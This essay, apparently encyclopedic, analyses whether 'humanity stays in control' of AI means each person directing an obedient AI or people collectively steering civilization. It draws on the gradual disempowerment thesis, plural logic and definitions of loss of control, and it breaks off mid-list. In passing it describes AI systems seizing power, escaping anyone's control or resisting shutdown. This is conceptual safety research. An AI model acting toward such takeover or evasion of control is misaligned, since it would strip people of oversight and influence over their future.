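# Distributive and collective readings of "humanity stays in control" in AI risk debates

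## What "humanity stays in control" can mean

Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) risk often come down to whether humanity will stay in control, meaning whether people will still decide what happens to them and their societies once machines do most of the work. Optimists and pessimists both use the phrase, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Suppose every adult has an AI assistant that does what its owner asks. A shop owner wants to keep her business alive, so her assistant takes over the ordering, then the accounts, then the work of her last employee, because the shop across the street has already done the same. A man nearing retirement asks for the best return on his savings, and his assistant invests them in companies that employ hardly anyone. A mayor asks for a balanced budget, and her assistant advises her to attract data centers, which soon pay the town more in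 tax than its residents do. No assistant lies or disobeys. After twenty years there is little paid work left, and the town's officials have little reason to listen to residents they no longer depend on. Nobody chose this outcome, and almost everyone would have preferred a different one, but anyone who held back alone would have lost a shop or some savings without changing the overall result.

On the **distributive reading**, "humanity stays in control" is true if each person, taken individually, stays in control of AI. This holds in that scenario, since each person directs an AI that obeys them. On the **collective reading**, the claim is true only if humanity as a whole steers what happens to civilization. This does not hold in that scenario, because the economy is heading somewhere that hardly any people want and they have no working means of changing its course. Similarly, drivers in a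 traffic jam each control their own car but do not control the jam.

"The students are under twenty" describes each student, while "the students surrounded the town hall" describes the group, because one student cannot surround a building. "Humans control AI" could describe either each human or humans as a group, and its grammar doesn't show which.

The two readings can also come apart the other way. Imagine a world with a handful of powerful AIs, all in public hands, where elected legislatures decide under a treaty what those AIs may do, and where most people never give an instruction to any AI in their lives. Humanity might then be in control collectively while the distributive claim is false. Philosophers call it the fallacy of composition to infer that a whole has a property only because each of its parts has it, and the fallacy of division to infer that each part has a property only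 because the whole does. The word "only" matters in both definitions. Someone who argues from obedient assistants to a humanity that steers its own future may still be right, but needs a further premise about how people with such assistants would act together. (Writers also sometimes mean only that a few humans direct the AIs that matter, or that humans added up still own most of the world's wealth.)

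### AIs that do what someone wants

The assistants in the example have a property that researchers call **intent alignment**. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined it on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". An intent-aligned AI can still misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, as a well-meaning human assistant can, and the instruction itself may be unwise.

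The person or organization on whose behalf an AI acts is its **principal**. Alignment between one AI and one human principal is **single-single alignment**. The term comes from the classification in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which sorts the ways people delegate tasks to AI by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, with humans listed first. A single/single case has one of each, and a multi/multi case has many of each. The town above is a multi/multi case made up entirely of single/single pairs in which the AI is aligned with its principal.

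Critch and Krueger let an institution count as a single human stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but they leave open when an institution meets that condition. So if companies and ministries were the only principals, every AI could be aligned with its principal while most people had no AI to direct. "Every AI obeys somebody" is therefore a weaker claim than "everybody has an AI that obeys them", and neither means that people together steer the outcome.

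Critch and Krueger also gave a reason, which they called the multiplicity thesis, to expect that a world of single/single pairs would not stay simple. Once one person can reliably delegate to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators can earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will want to reproduce it. The thesis moves the question from whether an AI obeys to whether many people with obedient AIs can manage what those AIs do together.

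Critch and Krueger set out two views of whether people and institutions would coordinate well enough to manage AI. On the optimistic view, they would do so by ordinary political means, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to ban the production of CFCs, 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. On the pessimistic view, the technology would develop faster than people and institutions could respond. Critch and Krueger's example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from interactions between trading algorithms run by competing parties. They did not choose between the views, and a few chosen examples could not have settled the question because they do not show how often coordination succeeds. Critch and Krueger argued that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems before the answer is known.

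### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest account of how the collective claim could fail without machines revolting. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger (of the 2020 report) and David Duvenaud released the paper in January 2025. A version appeared the same year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

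Most work on catastrophic AI risk has dealt with people who misuse AI deliberately, or with AI systems that seize power abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, in which AI improves and spreads without any sudden jump and people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step. The argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, respond to what people do and in turn shape the future. At present they are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly reward and produce what people want. Nothing makes this automatic.
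2. Two things keep them aligned. People act on them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
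5. The systems depend on one another, so that trouble in one makes the others worse. Wealth can influence regulation, for instance, and favorable regulation brings more wealth.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, humans end up disempowered, unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". That would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

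"Aligned" means something different in this list than in Christiano's definition. Christiano's intent alignment is a relation between an AI and its principal, while Kulveit and colleagues use the word for a relation between a whole system, such as a national economy, and the people who live under it. In the town above, every AI is aligned with its principal, but the town's systems are becoming less aligned with its people.

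Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Votes and purchases are **explicit influence**, which people use to push a system in a particular direction. **Implicit influence** comes from being needed. A company that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept, and a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if no official cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Such a state might hold elections as before, but they could have less effect each time.

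History offers some support. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but that even these states relied on people. That reliance left people some influence and meant that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Enough automation might remove that limit. The evidence for what would follow can only be indirect because, as they concede, nobody has seen a society without implicit influence. Pensioners hold a good deal of political power without working, as a skeptic might point out, but they live in societies that still run on other people's labor, so their example does not settle what happens when hardly anyone works.

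Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice this and stop it. Managers and officials who refuse to replace people with AI would lose out to those who do, and the pressures spread from one system to the next. For example, if voters try to protect jobs by law, companies that profit from automation have a motive to spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the more they automate, the more money they have to spend. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. Here the tools for solving the problem are also weakening.

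How bad the outcome would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In **relative disempowerment**, people's share of influence shrinks, though their lives may become more comfortable. In **absolute disempowerment**, they can no longer secure what they need to live, which is how Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence could lead to extinction. The objection that AI will make everybody richer is a reason to doubt absolute disempowerment, at least for as long as people keep the wealth, but it is not a reason to doubt relative disempowerment.

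### Why the reading matters

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that "methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome. Duvenaud, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at Anthropic, defended the same position in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. On this view, humans could lose control of the future even if AIs faithfully follow the goals of the people who operate them. Duvenaud put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. This is one researcher's judgment, and the six claims are not backed by a calculation that would yield such a figure.

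Critics hold that single-single alignment is nearly enough to keep humanity in control. They argue that people with faithful and wise AIs could ask them where things are heading, and the AIs would warn them of a slide into powerlessness and help them avoid it. On this view, people would lose control only if they failed to ask or ignored the answer. Some of these critics allow that problems only coordination can solve may be an exception. This is a large exception, because Kulveit and colleagues think they are describing a coordination problem.

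Part of this dispute is over what "humanity" and "humans" refer to. An argument about the advice a person would get from a faithful AI is mainly about individuals, while the six claims are about what people together can do to an economy or a state. Each side can be right about its own subject, in which case "humans stay in control" and "humans lose control" are both true, on different readings. The word "we" is also ambiguous. A participant in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggested that people close to AI development partly deceive themselves about "the identity of the 'we' they assume the AI will be aligned with". An engineer may be thinking of all humanity when the system's actual principal is a company or a government.

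The meaning of "alignment" varies too. Critch and Krueger used it to mean that an AI behaves well according to the values of another entity, which could be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. If "alignment is solved" means that AI serves the values of humanity as a whole, then the premise already contains much of the collective claim, which is not the case on Christiano's definition.

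Even if everyone agreed on what the phrase means, there would still be disagreement about whether well-advised people would manage to act together. If obedient AIs are nearly enough to keep humanity in control, the urgent task is to make AIs obedient. If they are not, Kulveit and colleagues are right to ask also for ways to measure how much influence people have lost, protections for the influence that remains, and a better understanding of how large numbers of AIs and institutions interact.

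The gradual disempowerment thesis reached the general public on 19 October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, by the reporter Shaun Raviv. Its standfirst uses collective language, quoting a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A day later the science and technology site Futurism took up the story in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026). The article quotes Kulveit's point that disempowerment needs no deliberate power grab by AI systems, and Jay Chooi, the head of a company that evaluates workplace robots, who thinks that solving it will take the whole of society. Yet many of the article's examples are distributive losses, in which individuals stop thinking for themselves, such as students who hand their homework to a chatbot or hikers stranded on a mountain after following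 an AI's plan. Such losses may well feed the larger process, but they are not evidence that humanity will lose control of the economy in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that could happen even to a population of alert and independent people.

A claim like "If everyone has an aligned AI, humanity will stay in control" can be analyzed in three steps. The first is to identify the reading of each half. "Everyone" is distributive, and "humanity" is most naturally collective, though the speaker may only mean everyone again. The second is to specify what control means. People might be able to stop an unwanted development if they all agreed to, yet have no way of reaching agreement, and the speaker should say whether that counts as control. The third is to find the premise that connects the two readings, which here is the unstated assumption that people with good advisers will coordinate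 when they need to.

The distributive and collective readings need different evidence. Tests that show AI assistants following their users' instructions support the distributive reading. Support for the collective reading would have to come from elsewhere, such as cases in which societies saw an unwanted change coming, agreed on a response and carried it out.

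## How to tell which reading a sentence has

"The students are tall" describes each student, and "the students surrounded the building" describes the group. "The students lifted the piano" could have either reading, since they may have lifted it together or each lifted it alone. The difference comes from the predicate, the part of the sentence that describes the students.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) defines a predicate as **distributive** if its meaning alone guarantees that it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them. "Are on the table" is distributive, because apples are on the table exactly when each apple is. Every other predicate is **collective**. "Form a circle" is collective, because people can form a circle although no single person does. "Lifted the piano" is also collective by this definition, even if each student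 lifted it, because its meaning doesn't guarantee that each did.

"Stay in control" works like "lifted the piano": it can be true of each person, of people together, or both. Such predicates are common. Winter and Scha's survey *Plurals* (2014) gives the example "Mary and Sue weigh 50kg", which can mean 50 kilograms between them or 50 kilograms each. Adding "together" or "each" removes the ambiguity. Winter and Scha also note that distributive claims about large groups allow exceptions in ordinary speech. "The girls were smiling" can be true if many of the girls smiled and one or two did not. Similarly, "people will have their own AIs" can be true even if newborn babies don't have them.

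### How verbs connect groups to their members

The linguist Remko Scha studied what happens when both the subject and the object of a sentence are plural, in a chapter of Groenendijk, Janssen and Stokhof's *Formal Methods in the Study of Language* (1981). On Scha's theory, "the boys" always refers to the group, and the verb determines what follows about the members. If the boys walk, each boy walks. If the boys gather, it does not follow that each boy gathers. Verbs with an object follow several patterns, which Scha illustrated with geometrical figures. Each pattern gives a different meaning to "humans direct the AIs":

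- "The squares contain the circles" is true if every circle is inside some square, and some squares may be empty. On this pattern, every AI has a human who directs it, but many humans may direct none.
- "The sides of rectangle 1 run parallel to the sides of rectangle 2" is true if every side of each rectangle is parallel to some side of the other. On this pattern, every human directs an AI and every AI has a human who directs it.
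- "The sides of rectangle 1 cross the sides of rectangle 2" is true if some sides cross some sides. On this pattern, one human who directs one AI is enough.

Even the parallel pattern, the most demanding of these, only pairs individual humans with individual AIs. It does not specify what the humans bring about jointly.

Scha also described a reading he called cumulative. "600 Dutch firms have 5000 American computers" normally means that 600 Dutch firms have at least one American computer and that these firms have 5,000 in total. It does not mean that each firm has 5,000, or that the firms bought them as a consortium. A statistic such as "two billion people run five billion AI agents" would likewise give two totals, and it would be equally true whether those people coordinated their agents or set them against each other.

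A sentence can also be true of smaller groups, rather than of each person or of everyone together. Scha noted that "six boys gather" can be true if two groups of three boys gather separately. Similarly, "people decide their own future" might be true because each country decides its own affairs, even if nobody decides matters that involve all countries, such as how fast they race to automate their armies. Winter and Scha observe that the same doubt arises with nouns that name groups, like "committee", since "the committees met" could describe one joint meeting or several separate ones. Likewise, "governments remain in control of AI" could mean that they control it jointly or that each does so separately.

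Logicians have two ways of answering readers who may distrust collective claims because they think only individuals act and there is no such thing as "humanity" that could steer anything. *The Logical Analysis of Plurals and Mass Terms* (Link 1983) treats the things that plurals refer to as sums. The sum of Mary and Sue is an individual, just as Mary is, and a predicate can be true of the sum without being true of Mary or of Sue. The philosopher George Boolos thought that plurals needed no additional object, so "the students surrounded the building" is about the students and nothing else. Whether his logic really avoids commitment to further objects remains controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But both accounts allow a group to do what no member does, so anyone who accepts that students can surround a building should accept that people could steer an outcome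 together, whether or not they actually do.

### Four readings in words and symbols

Symbols help show exactly where the readings of "humanity stays in control" differ. In standard logic each term stands for one thing, so logic teachers often tell students to rewrite "Alice and Bob are hungry" as "Alice is hungry and Bob is hungry". This does not work for "Alice and Bob formed a circle", so plural logic adds terms that stand for several things at once. Let *hh* stand for all the humans alive at the time in question, and let *x* ≺ *hh* mean that *x* is one of them. ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

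| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Each human directs some AI. | ∀*x* (*x* ≺ *hh* → ∃*y* (AI(*y*) ∧ Directs(*x*, *y*))) |
| Some-humans | Some human or humans direct the AIs that matter, so that each of these AIs has a human who directs it. | ∀*y* (Matters(*y*) → ∃*x* (*x* ≺ *hh* ∧ Directs(*x*, *y*))) |
| Pooled-share | The shares of the world's resources that humans hold add up to more than a threshold *t*, such as one half. | Σ share(*x*) > *t*, summing over every *x* ≺ *hh* |
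| Collective | Humans together steer outcome *O*. | Steer(*hh*, *O*) |

Only the collective formula applies a predicate to *hh* as a whole. The other three range over individual humans, using "every human", "some human" or a sum. What it takes to steer an outcome is a separate question. Here "steer" means only that what people jointly want affects what happens.

A plural term like *hh* picks out a fixed collection of people, and taking one person away leaves a different collection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "Humanity" still applies as people die and others are born, so the word "stays" makes "humanity stays in control" a claim about a series of populations, each of which has to meet the condition in its own time. The claim would not be true if one generation steered its future in a way that left the next unable to steer.

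None of the four readings entails any of the others. Six imaginary worlds are enough to show this:

| World | Distributive | Some-humans | Pooled-share | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition.** Everyone directs an obedient AI, there are no other AIs, and people own everything, but competition takes them somewhere hardly anyone wants to go. | true | true | true | false |
| **Toy assistants.** Everyone directs an obedient assistant, but the AIs that run banks and armies obey nobody and own most of the wealth. | true | false | false | false |
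| **One ruler.** One person directs all the powerful AIs and owns nearly everything. Nobody else has an AI. | false | true | true | false |
| **Idle owners.** People own most of the wealth through investment funds, but the AIs that manage the funds obey nobody, and no one directs any other AI. | false | false | true | false |
| **Minor traders.** A few officials direct the AIs that run armies and power grids. Millions of small trading AIs, none of which matters much alone, obey nobody and together own 60 percent of the wealth. | false | true | false | false |
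| **Assembly.** The joint vote of an elected assembly decides what AIs may do. No single person can instruct them, and they own most of the wealth. | false | false | false | true |

For each pair of readings, the table has a world in which one is true and the other false. In the competition world, the distributive, some-humans and pooled-share readings are all true but the collective reading is false, so establishing those three does not establish that humanity steers its future.

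The distributive reading implies the weaker claim that at least one human directs at least one AI. One hobbyist with a chatbot would make that true, so hardly anyone means this by "humanity stays in control". The some-humans reading is stronger because it concerns the AIs that matter. Without that condition, one person directing a toy assistant would be enough to make it true.

Whether the pooled-share reading is true of the assembly world depends on how one measures shares. If "share" means ownership, the humans there hold less than half of the world's resources. If it also includes influence through voting, their share is much larger, and the reading may be true. Anyone who makes a pooled-share claim should therefore say what they are adding up.

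### What changes between the distributive and the collective reading

Two things change between "each person directs an AI" and "people together steer what happens to civilization". The subject changes from each person to people together, and the object changes from one's own AI to the course of civilization. Since these changes are independent, there are four combinations:

| | Directing an AI | Steering the course of civilization |
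|---|---|---|
| **Each person** | Each person directs their own AI (the distributive reading). | Each person alone decides what happens to civilization. |
| **People together** | People jointly direct an AI that they share. | People together steer what happens to civilization (the collective reading). |

If two people want civilization to take different courses, at most one of them can get their way, so they cannot each decide its course alone. This is one reason "everyone will be in control" cannot simply be the distributive reading applied to bigger matters. People can jointly direct a shared AI, but this may have little effect on the wider world. The residents of an apartment building, for example, could vote on what their building's AI does and still have as little influence over the national economy as before.

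An argument can fail just because its subject shifts from each member of a group to the group as a whole. For example, if each resident is allowed to instruct the building's AI, it does not follow that the residents together can get what they want from it, because one may tell it to heat the stairwell and another to save fuel.

An inference about control can also fail just because its object changes, even when only one person is involved. An investor may have complete control over an AI that trades on her behalf and none over the market it trades in, so she can control her AI without controlling what happens to her savings. The argument that humanity will steer its future because people have obedient assistants changes both the subject, from individuals to humanity, and the object, from assistants to the future, so it needs support for both changes.

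The word "AI" makes the second change easy to miss. In "humans control AI" it is a mass noun, like "mud" or "progress", and Winter and Scha point out that English speakers do not measure such things by counting their smallest parts. "AI" here could refer to particular systems, to the technology in general or to its effects on society. With "humans control the AIs", a reader would at least think to ask which AIs and whose. A reader can often make the claim clearer by replacing "AI" with "their own AI systems" and then with "what AI does to the economy".

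### Four tests

The following tests help show which reading a writer needs. They work best on a whole argument, because a single sentence often allows several readings.

**1. Inserting "each", "together" or "at least some" can separate the readings.** "Humans will stay in control" becomes "each human will stay in control", "humans together will stay in control" or "at least some humans will stay in control". With many predicates, one version is obviously odd ("each student surrounded the building"), which settles the reading. With "stay in control", all three make sense, so the reader has to check which one the writer's evidence supports and which one the conclusion needs. If these differ, the argument has changed readings. "At least some" is worth trying even where it seems too weak. "Humans landed on the Moon in 1969" is true because four people did, though most people credit the whole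 species.

**2. Would the writer still call the sentence true if one person ruled the world through obedient AIs?** If so, it has the some-humans or the pooled-share reading, since the ruler is human and owns nearly everything. If not, it has the distributive or the collective reading. The some-humans and pooled-share readings differ in a case where the ruler still directs every powerful AI but AIs own most of the wealth. The sentence is then true on the some-humans reading but false on the pooled-share reading, if share means ownership.

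**3. Would the writer still say that humans are in control if everyone wanted a different outcome and it made no difference?** In this case everyone still has an obedient AI, but the outcome would be the same whatever people wanted. A writer who would withdraw the claim is using the collective reading, and one who would keep it is not. This is the most useful test for separating the distributive from the collective reading, because the ruler test gives the same answer for both.

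**4. Negate the sentence.** "The guests have arrived" suggests that all of them have, or nearly all. People usually take "the guests haven't arrived" to mean that none has, not just that some are missing. If half the guests are there, neither sentence seems right. Linguists call this **homogeneity** and have found it in English, Russian, Japanese and Hungarian. Adding "all" removes the effect, since "not all the guests have arrived" is plainly true when half are missing.

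On the distributive reading, "humans have lost control" could mean that no person still directs an AI, or that not every person does. If half of the population still directed obedient AIs and the other half did not, "humans have lost control" and "humans have not lost control" would both sound wrong, an effect linguists call homogeneity. Two people could then agree on all the facts and each reject the other's sentence. Asking whether all, most or some people have lost control avoids this problem.

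The negation test can also reveal which reading is at issue. Suppose someone answers "humans have lost control" with "but half of all people still have an AI that does what they ask". The claim was distributive if this seems like a serious reply, and probably collective if it seems beside the point. The collective reading has a similar ambiguity, but about outcomes rather than people. People might together decide what their schools teach but not how much paid work is left. "Humans don't steer what happens" could then mean that they steer none of the important outcomes or that they don't steer all of them. Naming the outcome removes this ambiguity.

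Aristotle described a similar difficulty in the fourth century BC. One of the misleading questions in *On Sophistical Refutations* asks whether a whole is good or bad when part of it is good and part is bad. Either answer is false of some part. Aristotle advised never giving a single answer to what is really more than one question, even if the same answer happens to be true of all of them, "for that is the death of discussion". "Has humanity lost control?" is a question of this kind.

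All four tests can be applied to the sentence "AI will remain a tool in human hands". "Each" does not fit well, since the sentence does not seem to mean that everyone will have an AI. The sentence stays true in a world with one human ruler. It also stays true if everyone wanted a different outcome and could not bring it about, because a tool can be in human hands and still have effects that nobody wants. Its negation, "AI will not remain a tool in human hands", suggests AIs that obey nobody. So the sentence has the some-humans reading. A writer who goes on to conclude that people will be able to decide how AI changes society has moved to the collective reading.

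### When the whole takes after its parts

The tests show which readings an argument uses, but not whether the step from one to the other is sound. Bad steps of this kind are traditionally called the fallacies of composition and division. The names go back to Aristotle, but in *On Sophistical Refutations*, combination and division are mistakes about which words belong together. "A man can walk while sitting" is true if it means that a sitting man has the ability to walk, and false if it means that a man can walk and sit at the same time. "Five is two and three" is true of two and three together, but separating them could lead to the conclusions that five is two and that five is three. According to the 2016 article *The fallacies of composition and division in Aristotle*, medieval logicians called these the fallacies of the composed and the divided sense. The article distinguishes Aristotle's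 fallacies from the modern ones of the same names.

The older version still matters for claims about what people *can* do. "People can stop using AI" is true in the divided sense if each person could stop, perhaps by losing a job or some savings. It does not follow that people can stop together, which would require a way to get everyone to stop at about the same time.

Aristotle came closer to the modern fallacies in two other passages. One concerns someone who has learned one thing from a teacher and discovered another alone. Everything this person knows was either learned or discovered, yet the two things were neither both learned nor both discovered. Aristotle's solution was that "what he knows" means each thing individually, not all the things collectively, which is the distinction between the distributive and collective readings. The other passage, in the *Rhetoric*, describes arguments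 that carry a property over from the parts to the whole, or from the whole to its parts. One example comes from a play about Orestes, who killed his mother because she had killed his father. The argument is that it is right for a woman who kills her husband to die, and right for a son to avenge his father, so Orestes did right. Aristotle replied that the two things may not make a right act when combined.

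Some inferences from parts to whole are sound, however, because a rule connects the two. If Mary and Sue each weigh 25 kilograms, they weigh 50 kilograms together, because weights add up. Even with weights, not every property carries over. If each suitcase weighs less than 20 kilograms, the luggage as a whole may still weigh more than that. Pooled shares also add up, so someone who knows what each person owns can work out what humans own in total. There is no such simple rule for steering, because people's efforts to influence an outcome can cancel out as well as add up.

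Spectators at a match show a different problem. Each person who stands up sees better if the people in front stay seated, but if everyone stands, most see no better than before. The conclusion "everyone will see better" is still distributive, because it is about each spectator's view. The mistake is to assume that what happens when one person acts also happens when everyone does. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014), a paper on the various meanings of "fallacy of composition", quotes a similar example about farmers. One farmer gains by grazing cattle on common land, but it does not follow that all the farmers would gain if they all did so.

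The same paper quotes a textbook that defines the fallacy as "treating a distributed characteristic as if it were collective". That definition covers the step from "each person directs an obedient AI" to "humanity steers its future", but not the examples of the spectators or the farmers. Both mistakes can occur in arguments about AI. "An obedient AI gives its owner an advantage over competitors, so if everyone had one, everyone would have an advantage" is the spectators' mistake. Someone who avoids it could still move without justification from what each person does to what people do together.

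The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, treat both fallacies as breaches of a rule of reasonable discussion that an argument must be valid or become valid once its unexpressed premises are stated. When someone calls an argument one of these fallacies, it is therefore useful to ask which premise is missing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies, every member of an investigative team is an excellent researcher. The team may still be a poor one if its members cannot work together, but adding the premise that they work together well makes it much more reasonable to conclude that the team is excellent.

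Adding the premise "if each person directs an obedient AI, then people together steer what happens" makes the argument from obedient AIs valid, but it only restates the step in question. A better premise would be one that people could check independently. Possible premises are that people with obedient AIs would find out what others want, that they could make agreements that hold even when someone would gain by breaking them, and that the AIs they direct include the ones that affect the outcome. Each of these could be true for some outcomes and false for others.

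Pointing out the missing premise does not show that it is false. To conclude that humanity *will* lose control, a critic needs a premise too, for example that competition would defeat any agreement people tried to make. Pessimists can also commit the fallacy of division by inferring that, because humanity as a whole no longer steers the economy, a particular person's assistant has stopped obeying. In the competition world, humanity loses that control even though every assistant still does exactly what its owner asks.

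## What it would take for humanity as a whole to be in control

The collective reading is true if humanity steers what happens to civilization. The word "steer" fits a driver, who has a destination in mind, watches the road and turns the wheel, better than it fits eight billion people. Humanity has no single mind that can form an intention, so testing whether it is in control requires a definition of control that does not assume a single controller.

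### Control as setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, when the result is not a foregone conclusion. Someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, since it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner does not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. According to the paper, the degree of reliability required depends on the context.

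The one who sets the goals need not be a single person or have a chief. One of their examples is Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mathematicians who set out in the 1930s to reformulate modern mathematics rigorously, and who met regularly to criticize every draft together. Whoever sets the goals, being in control has four aspects:

- **Goal-setting** is the ability to form attainable goals and to change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament lacks it.
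- A **control loop** senses what is happening, decides what to do about it and intervenes, again and again, as a thermostat and heater do.
- **Requisite variety**, a term from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails even if its thermostat works perfectly.
- **Goal alignment** means that the goals of the parts do not defeat the goals of the whole.

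Goal alignment matters most for the collective reading. Suppose a delivery company's driver steals the truck and everything in it. The driver has set a goal and reached it, so the driver is in control, but the company is not. Chin and colleagues also cite two booksellers on Amazon whose repricing software interacted until the price of one book passed 23 million dollars, which made a sale impossible. Neither seller's software had to go against its seller's instructions for this to happen. A whole can also be in control without controlling each part, as when a shepherd with a dog moves a flock where it should go without directing every sheep.

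Anyone who says "humans" are in control has to specify who is in control, and of which goals. Chin and colleagues distinguish three scales: the individual, the coordinated group (anything from a small firm to the international system) and humanity. People can lose control at one scale and keep it at another, so the losses of individual skill they also describe do not by themselves show that humanity has lost control.

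### Why humanity is not just a very large organization

Chin and colleagues argue that humanity differs in kind as well as in size from a company, which has a board, stated objectives and reporting lines that somebody designed. Humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people and countless institutions interact through culture, markets and competition between ideas. Control at this scale is humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, and people can lose it through many small, often reasonable decisions to delegate.

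The four aspects look different at this scale. Humanity's requisite variety comes from many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons, so one shock does not bring them all down. Chin and colleagues worry that reliance on a few similar AI models erodes this protection. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the market for businesses' API access to large language models. Customers of the same model may make the same mistake at the same time.

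They cite the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as examples of goal-setting. But global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for years after Kyoto, so a shared goal can exist without a means of reaching it.

Their account needs one correction before it can serve as a test. They allow observers to infer a group's goals from its behavior, for example that mathematics as a field aims to discover mathematical truths. If observers did the same for humanity, an arms race would show that humanity wants weapons and is getting them, and humanity could never lose control. Chin and colleagues come close to doing this when they write that humanity "occasionally decides" to do harmful things such as going to war. A test of the collective reading needs evidence of what people want that is independent of what happens, such as votes, surveys or the agreements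 their governments sign.

Chin and colleagues also leave for later work the cases in which several parties react strategically to one another, such as the town where every shop owner automates because the others do. Their framework can classify that outcome as a failure of goal alignment, but it does not predict when such failures will happen.

### Control over an AI system and control over outcomes

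Chin and colleagues found in their survey of the literature that writers on AI risk usually use "loss of control" to mean being unable to constrain an AI. They contrast this with losing control of what people ultimately care about, such as a reliable food supply. Official definitions follow the same pattern, including two reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control".

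*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) reviews a wider range of definitions of loss of control. The definitions differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people could regain control afterward, but they generally concern people's ability to manage, direct or intervene in the operation of AI systems. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature.

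Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define loss of control from the developer's point of view: it occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior. They set aside the scenario closest to gradual disempowerment, which the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control. In that scenario, people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee.

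The definitions also differ in whose control they mean. A world in which one dictator directed every powerful AI would not be "outside of anyone's control", so this wording fits the reading in which control by some humans is enough.

A narrow definition suits regulators because they can test whether a model resists being shut down, but they can't run a similar test on a whole civilization. Showing that AI systems are under control in this narrow sense does not show that humanity is in control, because people can lose control of an outcome even if no AI gains control of it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, which face evidence that is easy to fake with AI and hard to check. Even if every AI involved did exactly what its user asked, the courts would find it harder to establish the facts.

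### What individuals can lose and what only humanity can lose

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that people might lose if AI systems seized power.

**Domination** is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who decides on a team's training with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them. An AI could dominate one person and leave others alone, or it could dominate a whole people, much as an empire dominates a colony.

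**Incapacitation** is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social connections. Individuals suffer this loss, so "humanity is incapacitated" can only mean that all or most people are.

**Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilization. As Bales uses the term, it applies only to humanity as a whole, since hardly any individual has such influence to lose. To distinguish it from incapacitation, Bales describes a future in which people flourish and govern themselves on Earth while AIs build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. Nobody in that future is incapacitated, but humanity is largely disenfranchised because it has no say in most of what happens.

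Avoiding disenfranchisement is not enough for the collective reading to be true, because on Bales's definition the whims of one human dictator would count as human influence over civilization. In the competition world, everyone directs an obedient AI and hardly anyone likes the result. Nobody dominates anyone there, and people may live comfortably. Whether humanity is disenfranchised in that world depends on what "influence" means, because people's instructions cause the outcome but the outcome does not reflect their wishes. Bales designed these categories for AI takeover and set aside worlds that become too complex for people to shape. In a note, he relates disenfranchisement to the loss of what the philosopher Amy Allen calls "power-with", the ability to act with others toward shared ends. People in the competition world lack this ability.

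### Three criteria for collective control

At least three criteria could decide whether people together control an outcome:

- **Responsiveness:** the outcome depends on what people together want, so that if they wanted something else, something else would tend to happen.
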